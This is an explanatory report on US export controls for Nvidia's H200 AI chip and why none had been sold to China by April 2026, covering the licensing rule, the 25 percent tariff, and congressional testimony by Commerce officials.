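# Why no Nvidia H200 chips had been sold to China by April 2026

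## The H200 chip and the December 2025 decision to allow its sale

On April 22, 2026, three months after Washington formally allowed sales of the H200 to China, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate subcommittee that Nvidia had sold none of the chips to Chinese companies. He said this was because the Chinese government had not let its companies buy them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China*.

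### What the H200 is

The H200 is a graphics processing unit (GPU) for data centers, used mainly for artificial intelligence. Nvidia, the California company whose chips most AI developers rely on, designs it, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes it in Taiwan. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on a screen, which requires many small calculations at the same time. AI models require similar arithmetic.

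The H200 came out in 2024 as the most powerful chip in Nvidia's Hopper generation, which dates from 2022. Nvidia followed Hopper with Blackwell, and during 2026 it began moving the next generation, Rubin, into full production. The H200 was therefore one generation behind when President Trump approved its sale to China, and it is now two behind. It has the same processor as the H100, an earlier Hopper chip. According to SemiAnalysis's *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, it has 76 percent more memory than the H100 and 43 percent more bandwidth, which is the rate at which data moves between the memory and the processor.

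Companies use the chip for training, which means building an AI model from data, and for inference, which means running the finished model for users. Training depends mostly on how fast the chip calculates, while inference depends mostly on memory bandwidth, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each word or part of a word it generates. An older chip with plenty of fast memory can therefore stay useful for inference long after newer chips have surpassed its calculation speed.

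The H200 was also still used for training at the time of the decision. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that opposed the sale, reported that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters ran mainly on Hopper chips in December 2025, including the top seven. One of them, xAI's Colossus, had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 Blackwell-based chips in June 2025. The institute also estimated that developers train leading models on a given chip generation for about four years, which would keep Hopper in use for that purpose through 2026.

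The table compares the H200 with the H20, a weaker Hopper chip that Nvidia made for China, and the B200, a standard Blackwell chip. The H20 was the best chip that US rules let Chinese firms buy before the H200 decision, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

| Chip | Generation | Computing speed (trillion 16-bit operations per second) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) |
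| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | Hopper, cut down for China | 148 | 96 | 4.0 |
| H200 | Hopper | about 989 | 141 | 4.8 |
| B200 | Blackwell | about 2,250 | 180 | 8.0 |

These figures are Nvidia's own specifications or are calculated from them. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H200, but that assumes "sparse" data, in which half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. The ordinary, "dense" rate is half that, and US export rules use the dense rate. The B200's speed is Nvidia's total for an eight-chip server, halved in the same way and divided by eight. Its memory figures come from Nvidia's totals for a similar machine. The H20's figures are the official ones reported in Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*.

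The H20 has only 15 percent of the H200's computing speed, which matters most for training, but 83 percent of its memory bandwidth, which matters most for inference. Nvidia designed it this way because of how the US rules were written.

### How US chip controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the president power over exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls. BIS lists controlled products and decides which need a license for which destinations. The controls also apply to chips made in Taiwan, because the law covers foreign-made goods with enough US content, and BIS has extended its rules to advanced chips made abroad with US technology or equipment.

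BIS issued its first controls on high-performance AI chips for China in October 2022. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, describe the test. A chip needed a license if it met two conditions at once: it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and its total processing performance (TPP) was 4,800 or more. TPP has a simple definition:

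TPP = 2 × MAC × *b*

Here MAC is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second, in trillions, and *b* is the bit length of the numbers it processes. Each step counts as two operations, so TPP equals trillions of operations per second times bit length. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The H200's 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits give a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit.

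The 2022 rule restricted only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of the link between chips. It covered Nvidia's two best chips at the time, the A100 and the H100. Nvidia then slowed the link to 400 gigabytes per second, left the processors nearly unchanged, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek used the H800 to train its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

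BIS closed that route in October 2023 by controlling any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, regardless of its link speed. For less powerful chips, it added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. This was meant to stop buyers from combining many small, efficient chips to get around the limit. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368, just under a threshold at 2,400. Chips with a TPP above 1,600 also faced a performance density threshold of 3.2, and the H20's density is 2.9, according to *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (TweakTown, 2024). Neither measure includes memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could keep that high.

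A seller can legally export a chip that exceeds the export-control thresholds if it has an export license, which is the government's permission to ship a controlled product to a named buyer, often with conditions. The chance of getting a license depends on the review policy that BIS applies.

Until January 2026, the H200 fell under a presumption of denial for China, meaning officials would refuse an application unless there was a strong reason to approve it. BIS stated in 2023 that it could still consider and approve individual applications under the presumption, so it was not strictly a ban, though some trade lawyers describe it as a ban in all but name. BIS moved the H200 to case-by-case review in January 2026, as it announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Under case-by-case review, officials judge each application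 on its merits, with no presumption for or against approval.

The policy change did not grant anyone a license, and a license permits a sale without showing that one took place. Much of the confusion over H200 sales in 2026 comes from treating these steps as the same, so that "approved" in a headline could mean a new policy, a license for one buyer, or a shipment.

### The H20, barred and allowed again

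The H20 went through a smaller version of the same story in 2025, and the result shaped the H200 decision.

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to export the H20 to China, and five days later that the requirement would last indefinitely. The chip was still under the 2023 thresholds, so the government based the new requirement on the features Nvidia had left strong. It applied to the H20 and to any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. According to Nvidia's (2025) securities filing, officials said the requirement addressed the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The company warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and orders it could no longer use. In May, Nvidia (2025) reported that the actual charge was $4.5 billion and that it had sold $4.6 billion worth of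 H20s in the same quarter.

The administration reversed itself that summer. In July Lutnick played down the H20 as Nvidia's fourth-best chip. By August BIS had approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip, on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds. According to the Congressional Research Service, former officials objected that the government was trading a national security decision for revenue.

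China's internet regulator then summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security problems in the H20, and in September the government told Chinese firms to stop buying Nvidia products, according to *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington. ITIF took this as proof that Beijing cared more about its own chipmakers than about getting the best available hardware. The White House acted on another reading, that the H20 was too weak to justify depending on Nvidia and that China would be more receptive to a better chip.

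### The decision of December 8, 2025

Nvidia had first hoped to sell China a Blackwell chip. In November 2025 the administration rejected exports of a reduced version, which the press called the B30A, and Trump said that no one outside the United States would get the most advanced chips. Bloomberg reported on November 21 that Trump's team was discussing sales of the H200, the next option down. Senators cited that report in a letter to Lutnick, which is on the Senate Banking Committee's website. Trump announced his approval 17 days after the report, following what Bloomberg, in *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025), described as weeks of deliberations with advisers.

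*Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* (Albergotti, 2025), the first report of the decision, is the main public source for the White House's reasoning. Some officials believed that the controls had more or less failed, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba had built world-class models anyway and Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, was progressing quickly. They thought China's refusal of the H20 helped Huawei, which no longer had to compete with that chip. The H200 was meant as a compromise, less powerful than Nvidia's best chips but good enough that Beijing might let it in. Albergotti's sources were anonymous and the account is sympathetic to the decision, but it fits the order of events.

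Trump announced the decision on his social media platform, Truth Social, in a post that Kapoor (2025) quotes in *Trump says US will export Nvidia H200 chips to China*. Trump wrote that he had told Chinese President Xi Jinping the United States would let Nvidia ship H200s to "approved customers" in China and elsewhere, under conditions that protected national security. "President Xi responded positively!" he wrote, adding that "25% will be paid to the United States of America." He said American customers were already moving to Blackwell chips and would later move to Rubin, "neither of which are part of this deal." He also said the Commerce Department was finalizing the details and the same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and other US companies.

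Trump's post did not say what the 25 percent was a percentage of. The government later chose to collect it as a tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan. The post also left the Commerce Department to decide which customers to approve. Trump described Xi's reply but did not quote it, and even a friendly reply would not amount to a promise to admit the chips. Chinese authorities had spent the autumn steering companies away from Nvidia. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, immediately told Kapoor that "Beijing still has to let them in."

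The concession was large as measured by total processing performance (TPP), the metric the government uses in its export rules. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the most powerful Nvidia chip on sale in the United States, the Blackwell B300, with the most powerful one that Nvidia could export to China. The B300 had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, the previous limit, but has 3.54 times that of the H200, the same gap as there would be under the original 2022 rule. The 3.54 figure somewhat overstates Blackwell's advantage, because the B300 reaches its highest TPP with 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips like the H200 cannot process directly. With 8-bit numbers, which both generations support, the B300 is about 2.3 times as fast, according to Nvidia's specifications.

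### Who had a say

For a single H200 to reach a Chinese data center under this policy, several parties had to act, and their interests differed.

The US Commerce Department issues the licenses through BIS. It does not decide alone, since the departments of State, Defense and Energy also review applications. Lutnick told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that Commerce had worked out the H200 terms with the State Department and that Nvidia "must live with" them (BNN Bloomberg, *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China*, 2026). Congress has no part in individual licenses, but it can question officials and change the law. Some members of both parties, whom the press calls China hawks, oppose chip sales. A group of Senate Democrats called the December decision "a colossal economic and national security failure" almost as soon as Trump posted it.

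Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied the White House to allow the sales, and the company welcomed the decision as "a thoughtful balance," according to Boak (2025), in *Trump says he'll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to 'approved customers'*. But Nvidia still had to apply for licenses, accept their conditions and reserve production at TSMC for a market that might close again.

The likely buyers were China's big internet and cloud companies, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. They train their own AI models and run them for customers, and they had good reason to want the H200 because it was faster than any chip Chinese factories could supply. Even with an American license, they needed import approval from the Chinese government. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning body, reportedly decided on H200 purchases.

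## What Lutnick told the Senate, and whether the record supports it

Lutnick made the statement at a Senate Appropriations subcommittee hearing, where he was defending the Commerce Department's budget request for fiscal year 2027. The senators spent most of the session on rural broadband, fisheries, weather forecasts and the census. Technology sales to China came up in three short exchanges, each with a Democrat, which take up about six of the roughly 100 minutes in Rev's transcript, *Commerce Department Budget Hearing*.

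### The exchanges with Shaheen and Coons

Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire raised the subject first. She reminded Lutnick that at his confirmation hearing in 2025 he had said he wanted to stop China from "using our tools to compete with us." She asked him to assure the senators that the administration would stop any chip sales that would help China modernize its military. The day before, Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, had told the Armed Services Committee that he was concerned about China's access to advanced chips.

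Lutnick gave a narrower assurance than she wanted. "We are not selling our best chips to China under any circumstance," he said. He said the chips on offer were not Blackwells and dated from years ago. He also said Trump was striking a "delicate balance" with China, and added that "they have not bought any as of today."

Lutnick's assurance about the "best chips" was accurate, since Trump's December announcement had left out Blackwell and Rubin. But it did not answer Shaheen. Lutnick was comparing the chips with those Nvidia sells to Americans, while a chip's value to the Chinese military depends on how it compares with the chips China already has. Shaheen replied that the intelligence on the chips did not match his description and urged him to look at it, but did not say what it contained.

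Lutnick had not named the H200, and his "any" was vague enough that a same-day Washington Examiner article, *Lutnick says US isn't sending China 'best chips' despite Chinese demand* (2026), connected it with Blackwell chips. His exchange with Chris Coons of Delaware about 25 minutes later clarified which chips he meant.

Coons made the comparison that Lutnick had avoided, saying the H200 was six times as powerful as the H20 and well ahead of anything Chinese companies were making. The sixfold figure is about right for computing speed, but not for memory bandwidth. He then asked how many H200s Commerce had licensed for export, how many more it intended to license, and why Lutnick was confident that chips sold to a company like Alibaba would not reach the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military.

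Lutnick started to describe "the process" and said that the H200 was not in the top category before Coons interrupted. When he resumed, he said that Chinese cloud companies wanted to buy the chips but that their central government had not let them, because it wanted to keep their investment focused on domestic industry. "So we have not sold them chips as of yet," he said. Coons asked him to confirm that no H200s had gone to companies affiliated with China. "That's my understanding as I sit here with you today," Lutnick answered.

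In the transcript, Lutnick does not give a number of licenses or say that Commerce had issued any. He headed the department that issues them, so this was the part of Coons's question he was best placed to answer. He instead described decisions made in Beijing, and called that account "my understanding." Coons said the answer was encouraging and that he hoped the administration would reverse its decision and license no H200 sales. His time was up, and he did not ask for the numbers again until May.

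### The affiliates rule and who leads on China

The third exchange was about a different export control. BIS keeps an "Entity List" of foreign companies that US firms need a license to supply with controlled goods. A listed company could get around this by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025, BIS issued the affiliates rule, which closed that gap by extending the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies. According to Reuters, the rule would have restricted US technology exports to thousands of Chinese companies. The administration suspended it for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade negotiation with Beijing.

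Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, supported the administration's request to double BIS's budget. He asked whether Lutnick would commit to restoring the affiliates rule if Congress provided the money. Lutnick agreed that the rule was "a smart thing for the United States of America to consider," but said it was part of the balance of the whole trade agreement.

Reuters took this as an apparent retreat from a pledge to reimpose the rule in November 2026, when the suspension was due to end. The Washington Examiner reported the same words as a sign that the administration was open to reinstating it. Both readings are possible, since Lutnick neither dropped the rule nor promised to restore it, though Van Hollen had asked him for a commitment.

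Lutnick also played down his part. He said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer led the China trade team under Trump, and "I focus on the rest of the world," though he added that he was part of the team. Van Hollen complained that whenever he asked someone in the administration about the rule, they told him to ask somebody else.

A seller already needed a license to send a chip as fast as the H200 to any company in China, whoever owned it. Suspending the affiliates rule therefore wasn't holding up H200 sales, and restoring it would have done little to affect them. The exchange is more useful as evidence of how the administration was treating export controls. Three weeks before Trump was due to meet Xi in Beijing, Lutnick described a control he considered sensible as something to be weighed in a trade deal.

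### Whether Nvidia had really sold none

The best check on Lutnick's claim that no H200s had been sold is Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026), a filing that US securities law requires. It covers the three months to April 26, four days after the hearing. "No shipments of Data Center Hopper products to China occurred during the quarter," Nvidia wrote. The statement covers both the H200 and the H20. Nvidia also wrote that the US government began granting H200 licenses in February 2026, after the quarter had started, so it could not have shipped the chips under license before then.

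The filing is strong evidence because a company that misstates its shipments in such a document risks lawsuits and penalties, and Nvidia, which had lobbied for access to China, had no obvious reason to hide sales there. But it covers only Nvidia's own shipments, not chips that smugglers or resellers took into China without a license. Lutnick's answer did not address those chips either.

What the zero means depends on the word "sold," because a licensed sale of H200s has five stages:

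| Stage | Position on April 22, 2026 | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| License issued | Yes, for small amounts and specific customers, starting in February | Nvidia's quarterly report |
| Order placed | Yes, from "many customers"; quantities not public | Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on March 17 |
| Chip shipped | None | Nvidia's quarterly report |
| Chip admitted to China | None under these licenses | Follows from the lack of shipments |
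| Revenue booked | None | Nvidia's quarterly report |

The stages can come in a different order. A customer can place an order before Commerce issues the license, and Nvidia might book revenue before a chip enters mainland China if the customer takes delivery somewhere else. A chip that has left the factory in Taiwan still has to go through the United States for testing before it can reach a Chinese data center.

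Lutnick was therefore right if "sold" means delivered or paid for, but not if it also covers chips that Chinese companies had only ordered.

Nvidia had earlier sold few H20 chips even with licenses. Its revenue under the 2025 H20 licenses was about $60 million, a little over 1 percent of its H20 revenue in the quarter before the licensing requirement stopped sales.

### What Peters said in February

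David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, had given much the same answer two months before Lutnick. He testified on February 24 to the South and Central Asia Subcommittee of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. His prepared testimony (Peters 2026, in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*) is about catching people who break the rules, and the H200 came up during questioning.

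At a hearing, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, asked how many H200s the government had approved for sale to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Peters answered, "My understanding is that none so far," Alper reported for Reuters.

Those words could mean either that the government had approved no sales or that Nvidia had made none. Bloomberg and Alper both reported that Nvidia had made none. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn't sold a single H200 to China* reported that the department had yet to approve any sale, which fits the question better. The Sun Daily's *No Nvidia H200 AI chips sold in China despite eased US rules* (2026) has a longer version of the quotation, in which Peters says that "so far none have been sold." If that version is exact, he meant that Nvidia had sold none.

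The difference matters because, on Nvidia's earnings call a day later, chief financial officer Colette Kress said the US government had approved small amounts of H200s for customers based in China, but that Nvidia had yet to earn any revenue from them (Ma, 2026, *Nvidia secures license for H200 chip sale to China*). If Peters meant that Nvidia had sold none, he and Kress agree. If he meant that the government had approved none, his information was wrong or about to go out of date. That would not be very surprising, since he runs enforcement and the license was at most a few weeks old.

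Nvidia was not counting on much revenue from the license. With its results for the quarter that ended on January 25, published with that call, Nvidia forecast $78 billion of revenue for the next quarter, assuming none would come from data center computing in China.

Some later reports attribute Peters's answer to Lutnick. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Secretary says Nvidia still hasn't sold any H200 AI GPUs* (2026), published after the April hearing, says Lutnick made "the same statement in late February during a House hearing," but Peters made that statement. Lutnick testified on February 10 to the same Senate subcommittee he faced in April, which may have caused the mix-up. The error makes it look as if Lutnick gave the same answer before and after Nvidia announced its orders, when Peters gave the earlier one.

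### What Huang said in March

The change came on March 17, when Huang told reporters at GTC, Nvidia's annual conference in San Jose, "We've been licensed for many customers in China for H200," according to Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026). He said the company had received purchase orders from many customers and was restarting production. He also said the outlook was different from a couple of weeks earlier, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026). The Financial Times had recently reported that Nvidia had halted production of the chips meant for China.

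Huang's remarks about licenses and purchase orders, quoted by Kanchwala (2026) in *Nvidia Fires Up H200 AI Chip Production for China*, do not mention Chinese approval. Kanchwala nevertheless wrote that Huang had confirmed that the United States and China had both cleared the way for the sales. Huang's announcement is often described this way, including by Coons in a letter to Lutnick. Tom's Hardware, which had a reporter at the event, listed US export licenses, orders and restarted manufacturing in *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026), but not Chinese approval. Semafor's *Nvidia restarts H200 chip manufacturing for China* (2026) reported the same day that Nvidia had not yet delivered any chips and that it was still unclear whether China would accept them.

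Apart from the orders, the evidence suggests that Nvidia did not have Beijing's permission in any form it could rely on. Huang may have said something about Beijing that these reports do not quote. Someone could also easily infer Chinese approval from the orders, because a large Chinese company would be unlikely to order restricted American chips unless it expected to be allowed to import them, but that expectation would not mean Beijing had given permission.

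Two months after Huang spoke, Nvidia wrote in its quarterly report that it did "not yet know whether any imports will be allowed into China." It also wrote that, under the current rules and geopolitical conditions, it could not deliver a competitive data center product that both governments would approve. Nvidia's May 20 forecast of $91 billion in revenue for the following quarter again assumed none from data center computing in China. These statements would be hard to explain if Beijing had cleared the sales in March and stood by that decision.

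### Whether Lutnick and Huang contradict each other

On the most natural reading, Huang's and Lutnick's statements are compatible. Huang said that Nvidia had licenses and orders, and Lutnick said that Nvidia had not sold any chips because the Chinese government had not let its companies buy them. A company can have an export license and purchase orders and still be unable to deliver, and Nvidia's quarterly report describes roughly this situation.

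They could also both be right if Beijing changed its mind. It might have given some companies permission by March 17, then by April 22 withdrawn it or attached conditions that kept the chips out. What Chinese officials were telling the buyers would show whether that happened.

The two accounts do conflict if "bought" includes placing an order. Lutnick told Shaheen that the Chinese "have not bought any as of today," five weeks after Huang had said publicly that Nvidia had orders from many customers. By that definition, Lutnick's statement was false, although most people would not say they had bought something that the seller had not delivered and could not promise to deliver. The accounts also conflict if Huang did claim that Beijing had approved the sales without serious conditions, and in that case Nvidia's own filing supports Lutnick's account.

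The record supports Lutnick's statement that no H200s had been sold better than it supports his explanation. He blamed the whole delay on Beijing, but the American licenses covered only "small amounts" of H200s, so Nvidia could not have shipped many even if China had welcomed them. In February, Alper reported that shipments had stalled over the guardrails built into the process. On the day of the April hearing, Reuters cited sources who said that disagreements in both China and the United States over the terms of sale had held up the chips. Tom's Hardware cited reports of a bottleneck at BIS, where Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler was reportedly reviewing each application himself. Beijing did contribute to the delay, but Lutnick did not give the senators a license count, which would have let them judge how much of it was Washington's doing.

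### Coons's letter of May 5

Coons followed up on May 5 with a letter to Lutnick, citing what he saw as a contradiction between Lutnick's statements and Huang's and asking him to "clarify the facts" within a week. He asked how many H200s Commerce had licensed for export to China, how many more it planned to license, and how many had been shipped. *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick's statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026), the press release that includes the full letter, gives April 30 as the cutoff for shipments, while the letter itself says "as of today."

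Coons also wrote that Lutnick had testified that his department "has licensed the export" of the chips. The transcript contains no such testimony, although Nvidia's statements show that Commerce had issued licenses by then.

Neither Coons nor the Commerce Department appears to have published a reply. Nvidia's quarterly report later in May largely answered the question about shipments, showing none through April 26. Kessler was less precise on July 14, when he told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far," according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Information about the licenses came later. In November, Congress released information about the Nvidia and AMD chip sales to China that Commerce had approved, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions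 are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

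## The January 2026 export rule and the 25 percent charge

The licenses that Coons was asking about rested on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule issued on January 13, 2026, that took effect two days later. The bureau made the rule final without first asking for public comment, as the Export Control Reform Act allows. On January 14, President Trump signed a proclamation that placed a 25 percent tariff on the H200. The charge on Chinese sales depends on both documents, although the rule does not mention the tariff and the proclamation does not mention China. Because of the rule, H200s bound for China have to enter the United States, where the importer owes the government 25 percent of their value under the proclamation.

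### The limits on speed and memory

A chip can qualify for case-by-case review if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The 2022 and 2023 rules had no limit on memory bandwidth.

The H200, at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, is under the first limit:

TPP of the H200 = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Its memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second, so it comes to about three quarters of each limit. The B200, a Blackwell chip that performs about 2,250 trillion such operations per second, is far over the first:

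TPP of the B200 = 2,250 × 16 = 36,000

The B200 also has a bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second, so it fails both tests.

BIS seems to have set the limits with AMD's MI325X in mind. The rule names that chip alongside the H200 as an example of what qualifies. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well inside the limits, and so are some chips that do not exist yet. For example, a chip with half the B200's speed and half its bandwidth would have a TPP of 18,000 and would pass.

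The administration rejected a cut-down Blackwell for China in November 2025, and other parts of the rule exclude such a chip. BIS wrote in its summary that the policy covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States when it published the rule. The rule also ties a chip's volume in China to its volume in the United States, so a chip that no American customer has bought would have an allowance of zero.

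### What the exporter must show about supply

BIS asks the exporter for nine certifications. If the exporter neither includes them in the application nor promises to supply them before export, officials return to the presumption of denial. If the exporter supplies all nine, BIS decides the application on its merits and can still refuse it. BIS expected about 100 extra applications a year and estimated the added paperwork at 28.3 hours in total. That is about 17 minutes per application, which seems very little for nine certifications.

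The rule requires the exporter to show that sales to China will not delay any existing or new order from customers in the United States, allowing for normal lead times. This condition covers all of the exporter's advanced chips, so Nvidia could not meet it by having spare H200s if filling the Chinese order would delay an American company's order for Blackwell chips. The exporter must also show that it will not divert production capacity at chip factories such as TSMC's from equally or more advanced chips for American users.

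The foundry condition is hard to prove for newly made chips. Dong (2026) writes in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that TSMC's capacity is so tight that making more H200s displaces other companies' chips. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), filed in August, also mentions supply constraints. To test the certification, BIS would have to know which chips TSMC would have made instead and who would have received them, and it would depend on Nvidia's own records for much of that. The condition is far easier to meet with chips Nvidia already has in stock.

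The volume cap limits the total processing performance (TPP) of a given product that an exporter may send to China and Macau to 50 percent of the TPP it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The count runs from the product's launch to the date of the license application. In the introduction to the rule, BIS states the cap in units shipped rather than TPP, but the result is the same for the H200 because every H200 has the same TPP. H200s that American companies installed abroad do not count toward the American total.

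If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s for use in the United States by the day it applied, its exports to China could reach 300,000. The rule does not give the actual American total, but xAI's Colossus cluster alone had 50,000 H200s in June 2025, enough to allow 25,000 for China. No chips had been delivered by April 22, and licenses covered only small amounts, so the cap probably did not hold up the sales. It could matter later, because American customers had moved on to Blackwell and would add few H200s to the total.

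### Independent testing

Before a shipment of chips leaves the United States for China, an independent laboratory must test it. The lab can choose a representative sample instead of testing every chip. It measures TPP, memory bandwidth, the speed of the links to other chips, and the amount of memory in the chip's package, and confirms that each is at or below the figure in the license application. The exporter then sends the lab's certificate to BIS.

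The lab must have its headquarters in the United States, and no Chinese company may control it. It cannot own a stake in the buyer, the seller or anyone else in the transaction, or gain anything from the export beyond its testing fee. BIS can disqualify a lab at any time and for any reason. If BIS does this, exporters using it lose access to case-by-case review until they find another lab.

These tests would catch an exporter that shipped a faster chip than the one on its license. There is some reason to worry about this, since Nvidia has repeatedly modified chips to fit the US rules, and BIS also asks exporters to explain any change in a model's specifications since launch. But the H200 is a standard product, and its performance is not in serious dispute. A lab in the United States also cannot find out what happens to the chip in China. The Congressional Research Service cites press reporting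 that it is "widely accepted" that the review exists to let the government collect its 25 percent.

### Customers, remote users and the military

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. No company on the Entity List may take part in the transaction. The buyer also may not give a military user or a listed company remote access to the chips.

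Remote access matters because several of the likely buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, rent out computing power. The exporter must get the buyer's description of how it checks who its clients are, known as "know your customer" procedures, and pass it to BIS. The exporter must also describe the physical security at the buyer's site and list the intended remote users who are located in, or whose parent company is located in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. That list could include most of a Chinese cloud company's customers.

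BIS also put conditions on AI models trained on the chips. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not transfer the weights of such a model (the numbers that make it up) to anyone not disclosed in the license application, unless BIS agrees. The buyer also may not give a barred user remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

Read literally, this condition would stop a Chinese cloud company from using its H200s to train a model and then publishing the weights, because anyone can download published weights. Alibaba has released many of its models this way. BIS does not discuss publication in the rule, so it is unclear whether it meant to go that far. If it did, the companies most likely to buy the H200 would have less reason to train models on it.

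### What BIS can check

Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler described the policy as allowing sales "under controlled conditions," in a statement quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Some of these conditions give BIS much more control than others after the chips are exported.

| Condition | What BIS can check before shipment | What remains uncertain afterward |
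| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance limits | Laboratory results from a sample of each shipment | Very little |
| 50 percent cap | Nvidia's shipment records | Very little |
| US supply and foundry capacity | Order books and production plans, in part | Whether American customers wait longer |
| No barred buyers | The names of the companies in the transaction | Whether the chips stay with the named buyer |
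| Customer screening and site security | The buyer's written description | Whether the buyer does what it described |
| Remote users | A list of intended users | Who uses the chips |
| Military use and transfer of model weights | The exporter's certification, based on what the buyer tells it | Almost everything |

BIS says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate. But the rule does not require inspections of the Chinese data center, regular reports from the buyer, or a device in the chip that reveals its location, though BIS can add such terms to individual licenses.

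The exporter signs the certifications, although the buyer knows most of the facts about how the chips are used. If an Alibaba customer turned out to be working for the Chinese military, Nvidia would have vouched for something it could not see directly. The law firm ArentFox Schiff warned clients about this "certification risk" in the full title of its note.

### Why the chips must pass through the United States

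TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but BIS left the presumption of denial in place for chips shipped directly from there to China. Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) lists exports from abroad, reexports, and transfers within China as excluded. An H200 made in Taiwan can qualify for this review if it first goes to the United States for testing.

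A Chinese company that receives H200s under a license would need a separate license to resell them to another Chinese company, and that application would face the presumption of denial. BIS also kept the presumption for Chinese-owned buyers outside China, including for a data center in a country such as Malaysia.

BIS says the testing is meant to check performance, but it does not explain why a qualified lab in Taiwan could not do it.

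### How the tariff collects the 25 percent

Trump's proclamation was published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). It took effect at 12:01 a.m. on January 15, the same day as the export rule. The tariff is a percentage of the goods' value and applies to chips within either of two bands. One covers a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The other covers a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 with bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200. The tariff also applies to boards and servers that contain such a chip.

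The table sets four chips against the rule and the tariff. The H100's bandwidth follows from the H200's, which is 43 percent higher.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Within the export rule's limits | Within the tariff's bands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | about 3,350 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
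| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No | No |

The bands closely fit the H200 and the MI325X, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) names both as targets. Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* concludes that the rule and the tariff appear designed to cover the same chips. The two measures do not match completely. An H100 bound for China would meet the export rule's performance limits but owe no duty, because its memory is too slow for the tariff.

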